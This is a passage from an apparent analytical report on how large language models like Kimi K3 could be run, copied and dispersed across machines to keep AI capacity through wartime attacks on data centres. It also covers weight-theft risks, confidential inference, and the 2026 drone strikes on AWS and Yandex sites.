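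Engineers can also get more than one token from each pass through the weights by using speculative decoding, in which a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raised vLLM's speed to 370 tokens a second and LMSYS's to 423. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted an average of 4.7 tokens per pass on code and similarly predictable work, and 2.6 on creative writing. Even without the helper, more than 100 tokens a second is far faster than anyone can read.

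Eight B300s, which fit in one server, are enough because they have 2,304 gigabytes of memory between them. Eight chips of the previous type, the B200, have 1,536 gigabytes, which is about 25 gigabytes too few, according to the cloud company Spheron. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, the program that LMSYS tested, lists 16 B200s or H200s, 32 H100s, or 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards as alternatives, although SGLang had fully tested only two configurations, both on B300s. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, at a rental price of $64 an hour. Lambda, another cloud company, ran one copy across two servers with 16 chips between them.

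For efficiency, Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 chips joined by very fast connections. In a large group, each chip can hold fewer experts and receive enough tokens from many users to keep them busy, which lowers the cost of each token. A company that sells access to K3 has good reason to follow this advice, but someone who wants only one working copy after an attack can ignore it.

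### Running Kimi K3 on less

Eight data-centre chips are the practical minimum for good speed, but slower machines can run K3. A server with two ordinary processors and no AI chips can have more than 2 terabytes of memory and read about 1 terabyte a second. This limits it to about 7 tokens a second, and a real system would be slower, but that is usable for short answers. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, could average 20,000 tokens per answer. At 7 tokens a second, such an answer would take about three quarters of an hour.

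A well-equipped desktop could in principle run K3 too. Suppose it has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 111 gigabytes of weights that every token uses, and reads the chosen experts from a solid-state drive at 7 gigabytes a second. Each token would take about five seconds, so a 20,000-token answer would take more than a day.

Another option is to divide one copy among many homes. A single layer of K3 takes up about 17 gigabytes, so a gaming card with 32 gigabytes can hold only one. The model would need about 92 homes, and each token would pass through all of them in turn. If every hop over the internet took 10 milliseconds, the homes would produce roughly one token a second. Survival is a harder problem. Scattering complete copies protects a model, but a copy divided among homes stops working if any one of them drops out. If each home has a 91 per cent chance of surviving an attack,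 the chance that all 92 survive is about one in 6,000. Spare homes would improve the odds, but each would need another card and a duplicate of part of the model.

### Copying the files

Copying a complete set of K3's files takes about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second and 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, assuming the line runs at full speed. A 36-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 19 gigabytes, so copying it takes about two and a half minutes at the lower speed and 16 seconds at the higher.

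One source sending K3 to 1,000 server rooms, one after another at 10 gigabits per second, would need two weeks. If every room that has the files passes them on, the number of copies doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough and take three and a half hours. A country with a day's warning could finish in time if its server rooms had such connections. The files also fit on one 2-terabyte drive, which a courier can carry.

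An attack may well damage the network, so a cautious government would place the copies beforehand and replace them whenever a better model appeared. Starting a stored copy is fairly quick. Hyperstack's K3 was answering requests eleven minutes after engineers started the software. But the server room also needs enough free memory, so if its chips already run another model, its operators have to stop that model first.

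### From phone to data centre

The table lists the main sizes of machine, from a phone to a large data centre. The power figures are rounded manufacturers' ratings, except for the phone and the data centre, which are typical values. The models are examples that fit on each machine, since no single ranking covers every size.

| Machine | Memory | Power | Example of a model it can run, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
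| Phone | 8 to 16 GB, shared with other apps | about 5 W | K2-Horizon, 0.9 billion parameters |
| Gaming computer with one RTX 5090 | 32 GB on the card | 575 W for the card | K2-Horizon, 32 or 36 billion |
| Server with eight H200s | 1.1 TB | about 10 kW | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion |
| Server with eight B300s | 2.3 TB | about 14 kW | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |
| Rack with 72 GB300s | about 20 TB | about 130 kW | Kimi K3, for many users at once |
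| Large data centre | thousands of racks | hundreds of MW | Many copies of any of these |

The smallest K2-Horizon model is designed for phones. At 4 bits it takes up about half a gigabyte, and a phone that reads 70 gigabytes a second could produce up to 140 tokens a second with it. A phone could also hold the family's 3.7-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 2 gigabytes, but could produce at most about 35 tokens a second with it. Sustained use would drain the battery and heat the phone, probably slowing it after a few minutes.

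A gaming computer runs from an ordinary wall socket. Epoch AI puts the limit for an RTX 5090 at about 40 billion parameters, assuming a conversation of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the limit would fall to about 25 billion, based on Epoch AI's figures for the memory used by the conversation record. Mixture-of-experts models can also use a desktop's main memory, which is slower and cheaper. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, uses 23 billion per token, and would take up about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. A desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 90 gigabytes a second could run it at up to 7 tokens a second, though few households own such a machine.

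An eight-chip server draws about as much power as a dozen American homes. It is loud and needs its own circuits and cooling, but a university, hospital or medium-sized company can house one. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* describes how Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, runs Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter predecessor of K3, on a server with eight H200s. The later K2.6 runs on the same hardware or on four B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. Machines running K3 are easier to hide if their chips are newer, because eight B300s draw about 14 kilowatts, while 32 H100s fill four servers and draw about 40.

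The 72-chip rack draws about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so most existing server rooms would have to be rebuilt to house one. It meets Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 chips. At K3's average of about 0.56 bytes per parameter, the rack's memory could hold a model with more than 30 trillion parameters. A large data centre has thousands of these racks, which adds capacity, but a copy of K3 is no more capable there than on a single server.

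### How far scattered models trail the frontier

A model that fits on a gaming card is weaker than the best model in a data centre. Using models released up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card trail the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the time between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, including those two, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

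These figures may overstate how capable small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use could be longer. But Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely on the card. Including large mixture-of-experts models that run partly from main memory would shorten the lag modestly, though they run more slowly.

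Newer scores from Epoch AI suggest that the lag was still in this range early in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on an RTX 5090, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3. The small model was therefore at least ten months behind at release, although its plausible range of 141 to 151 could shift that estimate by several months. Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.5 Plus, with 397 billion parameters, scored only 146.1, so a home user who buys much more memory may gain little on this index.

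Larger machines can run stronger models whose weights are public. Epoch AI compared these open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

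The four-month figure depends on a generous rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the simulated re-runs that Epoch AI uses to measure uncertainty. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the gap rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November.

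Epoch AI gives two reasons why even a six-month lag may be an underestimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders have not seen, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading closed companies also do not always release their most capable models, and the index includes only models with enough public results. For instance, Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. A government comparing its surviving models with an opponent's best would have to allow for systems that nobody outside the opponent's laboratories has tested.

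Kimi K3 appeared two months after the period Epoch AI studied. Moonshot itself says K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the company's own figures, K3 came within a point of both on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It scored 10 points below Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with neither model using tools. Moonshot reports that K3 beat both rivals on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, but notes that Fable 5 switched to fallback responses on 35 per cent of those tasks, which may have lowered its score.

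### Homes, server rooms and data centres

Home computers can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters at a good speed, and these models are as capable as the leading models were roughly a year earlier. The computers draw little power, are already spread across whole countries, and can each store a complete copy of a model's files.

Server rooms can run much stronger models. An eight-B300 server can hold K3 or a somewhat larger model, up to about 4 trillion parameters at K3's average size per parameter, before allowing memory for conversations. Two to four older servers can do the same work together. Machines of this size matter most for the second premise, because they can run open-weight models some four to six months behind the frontier in buildings that look like any other office or laboratory.

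Larger models need a rack or a cluster of servers, and so at least a small data centre. The leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot say how many current models are this large. Ownership may be a bigger obstacle than hardware to dispersing a closed model. A company could put its newest model on any server with enough memory, and that copy would not lag behind the frontier, but the risk of theft would grow. Based on published sizes, one copy of the largest open model needs about one hundred-thousandth of the power that Colossus 2 supplies to its computers.

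## How much AI work a scattered fleet could do

The value of the servers that survive an attack depends on how many people they can serve as well as how well they answer. One surviving server can answer a question as well as the developer's whole fleet could before the attack, but only for a limited number of people at once. OpenAI's products alone have around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

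A large loss of capacity can also reduce capability in practice. For example, a reasoning model might write an average of 20,000 tokens before it answers. If an attack destroys nine tenths of the machines and demand stays the same, the operator has to turn away nine requests in ten or cut that average to 2,000. Models generally do worse on hard problems when they reason less. A government at war would probably turn people away and reserve the machines for officials, engineers and the armed forces, who might notice little change.

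### Why large sites serve users more cheaply

Copies of a model can run independently, so a company could serve its customers from thousands of small server rooms. Large sites produce tokens more cheaply, mainly because of batching, which means generating tokens for many users in the same pass through the weights.

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the researchers work through the case of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the GB300. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass over all the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds, however many users share it. For each user, the rack also reads the record of that user's conversation, but at about 8,500 tokens this adds only 0.0005 milliseconds. If B users each want a reply of 1,000 tokens, memory reads take:

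time in milliseconds = 868 + 0.5B

With 100 users, each user waits 918 milliseconds and the whole rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, each waits 1,303 milliseconds, or 42 per cent longer, and the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second, six times as many. Beyond about 870 users, larger batches no longer raise output, because the users' 8,000-token prompts already keep the arithmetic units fully busy. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit is about 130 users.

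Real racks do less than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of the earlier Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. With those adjustments, the rack's estimated output is about 400,000 tokens a second. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled a related trade-off between the cost of each token and how fast each user receives them. Faster replies need smaller batches, so they cost more, and an operator short of machines can often serve more people by making everyone wait longer.

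Large sites can also run the two stages of a request on separate groups of chips, each tuned for its stage. The first stage, prefill, processes all the prompt's tokens together and is limited by arithmetic speed. The second, decoding, generates the reply one token at a time and is limited by memory bandwidth. The conversation record has to move between the groups after prefill. By Epoch AI's figures, the record of a 128,000-token conversation with K2.6 takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line between two buildings would take 3.6 seconds to carry it. Both groups therefore need to share the fast links inside one site. A small server room can instead overlap the two stages on the same chips, which recovers part of the gain.

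Benchmarks on real hardware suggest the same. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes tests that replay recorded sessions of coding agents, with up to 200 turns each and an average input of about 27,000 tokens. The testers raise the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses its speed targets. Full racks, which could split prefill from decoding, served more agents per megawatt than single servers did. Nvidia tuned the set-ups for its newest chips, while Artificial Analysis built those for the older H200 and for AMD's chips, so the results may overstate the gap between generations.

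Scattering also wastes memory, because every site needs its own copy of the weights. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 20.7 terabytes of memory, and one copy of Kimi K3 leaves 19.2 terabytes for conversations. If the same 72 chips sit in nine separate servers, nine copies of K3 fill 14 terabytes and leave only 6.7, about a third as much. For K2.6, at 500 gigabytes, scattering reduces the space for conversations by only a fifth. Operators can move conversation records to slower memory or solid-state drives, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, writes that long agent sessions make this necessary.

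Finally, large sites even out demand. Suppose a server room runs 100 agents on average and requests arrive independently. The number of agents will usually vary by about 10 either way, so the room needs capacity for about 130 to turn almost nobody away. A site that averages 10,000 agents needs capacity for only about 10,300, while a hundred separate rooms would need 13,000 in total unless they could pass requests to one another over a working network.

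These savings matter a great deal to companies that sell tokens but less to a country that has lost its large sites, which would be willing to pay two or three times as much for each token it still needs.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five best-equipped American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the evidence differs greatly from one developer to the next.

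| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's estimated chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's estimated chips and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
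| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Estimates for its Memphis sites |

All of these figures are estimates rather than counts of chips. OpenAI's comes closest to a measurement because the company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts, but Epoch AI still had to infer which chips used that power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The other estimates have weaker evidence, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that the simulations behind all the estimates involve some guesswork.

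The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were working. The five developers would then have used about 38 per cent of the working total. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were working and the share could be near half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. The rest of the world's AI chips run smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else, and a developer could borrow some of them after an attack.

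The pool may shrink, because OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year while the world's has grown roughly threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept growing that much faster than the world, their joint share of its compute would double in about two and a half years.

A developer's total compute is also a poor measure of how much would survive an attack. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI had around 550,000 of its 615,000 at Colossus 1 and 2, so two successful strikes could have destroyed about nine tenths of its compute.

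### How much of the compute does inference

Estimates of the inference share range from a third to two thirds. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, cites figures from the consultancy Deloitte that put inference at a third of AI computing power in 2023, half in 2025 and an expected two thirds in 2026. WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026), a press release from a data storage company, cites 451 Research for 34 per cent in 2026, rising to 46 per cent by 2030, but this is a share of spending on AI infrastructure rather than computing power. The newsletter also cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner for cloud infrastructure built for AI, with $23.3 billion for inference and $19 billion for training, which makes inference 55 per cent.

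Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. An attacked developer could switch its surviving research chips to inference, so it would not be limited to the chips that served users before.

Inference capacity is growing faster than raw compute. H100-equivalents compare chips by peak 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out much of what determines inference speed. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used it to estimate how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do. This capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. According to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год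 в 4,6 раза* (2026), the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 4.2 to 5.1 times, and assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens.

Both growth figures come from a model. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The growth rate could still be right if other chips fall short by a similar proportion. If capacity multiplies by 4.6 each year, losing 78 per cent of it would return a fleet to its level of twelve months earlier. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the step from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. It models an 8-fold gain per chip from that step and a 2.2-fold gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's next generation.

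The eightfold gain also affects dispersal, because a GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents. In long agent sessions, it therefore does about three times as much work per H100-equivalent as an H200. If the large sites hold the newest chips and the small ones hold older chips, an attack on the large sites removes a larger share of inference capacity than of H100-equivalents.

### A developer that loses its ten largest sites

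Suppose a developer has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. An attack destroys its ten largest sites, which hold 90 per cent of that capacity. The other 170,000 H100-equivalents, in smaller sites, still have power and a copy of the weights.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce if every one of them ran Kimi K2.6. There were about 3.4 million chips, or 8.6 million H100-equivalents if each counts as 2.5. Each request asks for 1,000 tokens of output, and each user receives at least 35 tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, close to the average in Artificial Analysis' coding sessions, the chips produce 6 billion tokens a second, or about 700 per H100-equivalent. With 128,000 tokens of input, they produce 500 million, or about 58 per H100-equivalent. The number of agents working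 at once is then:

agents = H100-equivalents × tokens per second for each / 35

| Situation | H100-equivalents on inference | Agents, 25,000-token input | Agents, 128,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, half the fleet on inference | 850,000 | 17 million | 1.4 million |
| After it, with 2% of the fleet left | 34,000 | 680,000 | 56,000 |
| After it, with 10% left | 170,000 | 3.4 million | 280,000 |
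| After it, with 30% left | 510,000 | 10 million | 850,000 |
| With 10% left, plus a tenth of other American chips | 880,000 | 18 million | 1.5 million |

Even 3.4 million agents, each writing 35 tokens a second around the clock, would produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees recently used about a million output tokens each per day. At that rate, the surviving chips could supply ten million people, or about 850,000 people if the inputs were long.

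These numbers depend heavily on several assumptions. If the surviving chips were all H200s, they could run roughly 90,000 agents with long inputs instead of 280,000. A larger model would also cut the total, perhaps in proportion to its active weights, and the developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes. But Epoch AI's calculation assumes that chips process the whole input again for every request. Real agents reuse most of their stored context and pause while programs run, so the same chips could serve more of them. The count should be right to within a factor of ten, but probably not much better.

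The last row of the table shows what a developer could gain by borrowing compute. About 10 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025 were outside the five developers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of installed compute at 72 per cent. If that share also holds for these 10 million, about 7 million of them are American, and a tenth of those would replace all the inference capacity the developer lost. A Chinese developer would have far less to draw on, since all of China has perhaps 2 million.

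Developers already rent chips on this scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. But the market has little spare capacity, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. A developer that needed chips would have to outbid other users, or a government would have to take chips from them. Many of those chips are also in large data centres that the same attack could hit. Building new small sites would take months. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports a claim by Positron AI, which sells inference servers, that a modular data centre can start producing tokens 90 to 120 days after its owner has land and power.

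### More copies, more places to steal from

A developer that rents another company's chips has to load its weights onto machines that somebody else runs, which is a serious security risk for a closed model. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* warned that a thief with stolen weights could abuse the model almost without restraint. A 2026 RAND follow-up contrasts weights, which a company can centralise and secure, with its researchers' know-how, which many people carry around with them. Dispersing a model gives up the security of keeping its weights in one place.

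The risk of theft grows quickly with the number of sites. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft among n sites is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten sites, 63 per cent for a hundred, and nearly 100 per cent for a thousand. Dispersal helps the defender, who needs only one copy to survive, but it also helps a thief, who needs to steal only one. Sites that run the same software are not independent, though, because the same method of theft might work on all of them or none.

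Security specialists therefore want fewer locations. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes keep model weights on their own laptops, and predicts that companies will increasingly confine the weights to data centres. RAND's scale of protection runs from Security Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Security Level 5, which is far beyond what an ordinary company's server room provides. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines Level 5 as protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers.

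RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a data centre designed to keep model weights from being stolen. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in one direction only, so a line that carries requests in can't carry the weights out. The answers still have to leave by some route, so the design uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between parts. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response, which a government would want to continue after an attack, but says their limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

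Such centres could be much smaller than a training site, since one copy of a large model fits on one server. But each would need its own guards and specialised equipment, so a country might afford ten or twenty but probably not a thousand. A purpose-built, guarded facility is also easier to identify than a server in a hospital basement, though a government could hide a small one on an existing military base.

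Open-weight models avoid the conflict, because anyone can already download them. A country could keep its best closed model in a few guarded centres and scatter an open one everywhere else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, so the scattered machines would be somewhat behind on work that matters in a war. An opponent would also know what those machines could do, since it could run the same model.

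### Encrypted copies

Hardware encryption might allow a developer to scatter a closed model without exposing it. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, set out how to use one for inference in a paper on confidential inference. An encrypted copy of the weights could sit at a remote site for months. When someone needed it, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

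1. The server produces a signed statement that its hardware is genuine and that it is running approved software. Engineers call this attestation.
2. The developer's key service checks the statement and sends the decryption key.
3. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area and answers requests from there.

Either the AI chip itself has the protection built in, or a protected ordinary processor extends it to a chip that does not.

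Encrypting stored files is routine, so a thief who takes a drive without the key gets nothing useful. Protecting the weights while a model runs is much less certain, because they have to be readable somewhere in the hardware, and someone who seizes the server has time to work on it undisturbed. Irregular calls the paper "a critical step toward a future" of cryptographic guarantees, which implies that those guarantees don't exist yet. RAND says its secure centres could be built today with proven technology, but it also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system is still unproven.

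Support for confidential computing also varies by chip. The newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reported after November 2025 that Google's TPUs did not yet offer it, and warned that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. TPU v7s account for about 14 per cent of the world's estimated inference capacity for agents. A developer that borrowed whatever chips it could find after an attack would have to leave some unused or accept the risk to its weights.

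Surviving copies of the model would also stay locked if the key service was at one of the destroyed sites or the network was down. The developer could store a key at every site, but a thief who broke in might then take both the drive and the key. The developer could instead split each key among several local officials so that none of them could unlock the model alone, but enough of them would then have to survive the attack and reach the server.

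## What the 2026 attacks on data centres destroyed

The attack on a developer's ten largest sites was hypothetical, because there was little real evidence to draw on before 2026. According to *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, the first deliberate wartime attack on a large data centre came on 1 March, when Iranian Shahed drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Later in the year, Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. Nearly all the targets were cloud or telecommunications sites, which store data and run software for many customers.

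### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Iran was retaliating for air strikes that the United States and Israel had begun the day before. Another drone strike landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it too. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Delo considers it unclear whether Iran hit the Bahrain site on purpose.

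The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and in some places the water used to put out the fires did further damage, according to an AWS statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on when Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) appeared.

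AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into availability zones of one or more data centres. Customers can spread their software and data over several zones to keep working if one fails. In the UAE, the drones hit two of the three zones. The third kept running, but the damage indirectly affected some services there, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. AWS gave priority to its main storage and database services because many others depended on them.

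AWS advised customers to move to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain moved within weeks. In April, a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes this to another drone strike, though AWS reported only a disruption. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

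On 15 September, AWS announced that it had exhausted every option and could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to the Reuters report *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The loss in Bahrain covered the whole region, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the losses as data held at two facilities. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones and had set no date for either region to return.

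### Strikes on Ukrainian and Russian sites

Russia attacked a series of Ukrainian data centres in September and early October. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, lists sites of De Novo, Vodafone and UkrSibbank in Kyiv among them. The article follows the account of Russia's defence ministry, which says the sites served the Ukrainian armed forces, and gives few details of the damage.

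A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, but only about one in twenty of its customers felt any effect. The company had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, its president told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article.

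Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, the Russian internet company that runs a search engine, email, taxis and cloud services. Drones hit its data centres at Sasovo on the night of 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October, according to 1news.az's *«Яндекс» потерял часть данных клиентов Cloud после ударов*. The Sasovo zone lost power at 1.44 a.m., and a fire shut down the entire site. By 8.26, Yandex had moved its work to other zones, but it warned that it might limit requests for new capacity, according to Коммерсантъ's *Что известно об атаке БПЛА на дата-центр «Яндекса»*.

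The regional governor said that air defences shot down 26 drones on the night of the Kaluga attack, according to Ведомости's *Что известно об атаках дронов на дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026), but the attack still knocked out several modules at the site. The site has more than 3,800 server racks and a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to CNews' *Украинскими БПЛА атакован второй дата-центр «Яндекса»* (2026). Two nights later, the Vladimir site shut down completely.

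News sites, banks and shopping services across Russia also failed on 8 October, partly because of the Yandex strike and partly because Curator, a company that shields websites from malicious traffic, had a technical fault the same day.

In the week after the Vladimir strike, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A senior Sberbank executive confirmed an attack on the bank's data centre at Balakovo but said all services were working normally, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026). An unfinished site would have had few services to interrupt. *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, reports faults at Sberbank and in its AI assistant GigaChat, but doesn't show that the strike on the bank's own site caused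 them.

Russia continued its attacks into the winter. Its Geran drones, a version of the Shahed, hit the server rooms of an MKM Telecom data centre, according to Аргументы и Факты's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026), published on 22 November. On the night of 2 December, drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. Neither side had disclosed the extent of the damage when CNews reported the strike.

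### How long recovery took

Yandex's services recovered at different speeds. Its advertising service, Yandex Direct, resumed in the week of 19 October, according to 72news.ru's *Яндекс объявил финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026). Its file storage service, Yandex Disk, was still recovering when the company announced on 26 October that it was moving its supercomputers, according to 360.ru's *«Яндекс» вывез три суперкомпьютера в новые места*.

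| Service or region | First strike | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex Cloud work from Sasovo | 8 October | Moved to other zones within 7 hours |
| Yandex Mail | 8 October | Back within hours after the first strike |
| Yandex Direct | 8 October | About two weeks |
| All Yandex services | 8 October | Yandex reported them restored on 29 October, after three weeks |
| AWS in the UAE | 1 March | Two zones still under repair in mid-September, data in the third lost |
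| AWS in Bahrain | 1 March | Offline from April, next update due in early 2027 |

Restoring a service is easier than recovering its data. On 10 November, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data, according to Zakon.kz's *Восстановить невозможно* (2026). The other 2.84 per cent was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. A finished model's weights don't change, so one copy at a distant site is enough to recover them, whereas a bank's records change every second and are awkward to keep in two places.

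Customers also need working machines to restore their backups. AWS customers could move to the company's other regions, but Yandex had to arrange for three competitors, Selectel, K2 Cloud and VK Cloud, to take in some of its customers. October's strikes also hit a site linked to VK, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Industry sources estimated that customers were already using nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud resources. Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data-centre capacity, less than the capacity of the Kaluga site alone.

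President Vladimir Putin responded by ordering private data centres to set aside 10 per cent of their capacity. Owners may use it until a government subcommission asks for it, and must then hand it over within 24 hours. A government could requisition AI chips in the same way. Some Russian companies looked for reserve sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, but Russia's strict data-localisation rules can limit the use of servers abroad (Mint, 2026). Ukrainian providers have used servers in the European Union.

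### Yandex's supercomputers

The strikes also hit two sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). All three use Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Between November 2021 and June 2026, Chervonenkis fell from 19th to 101st on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, Lyapunov from 40th to 161st, and Galushkin from 36th to 134th.

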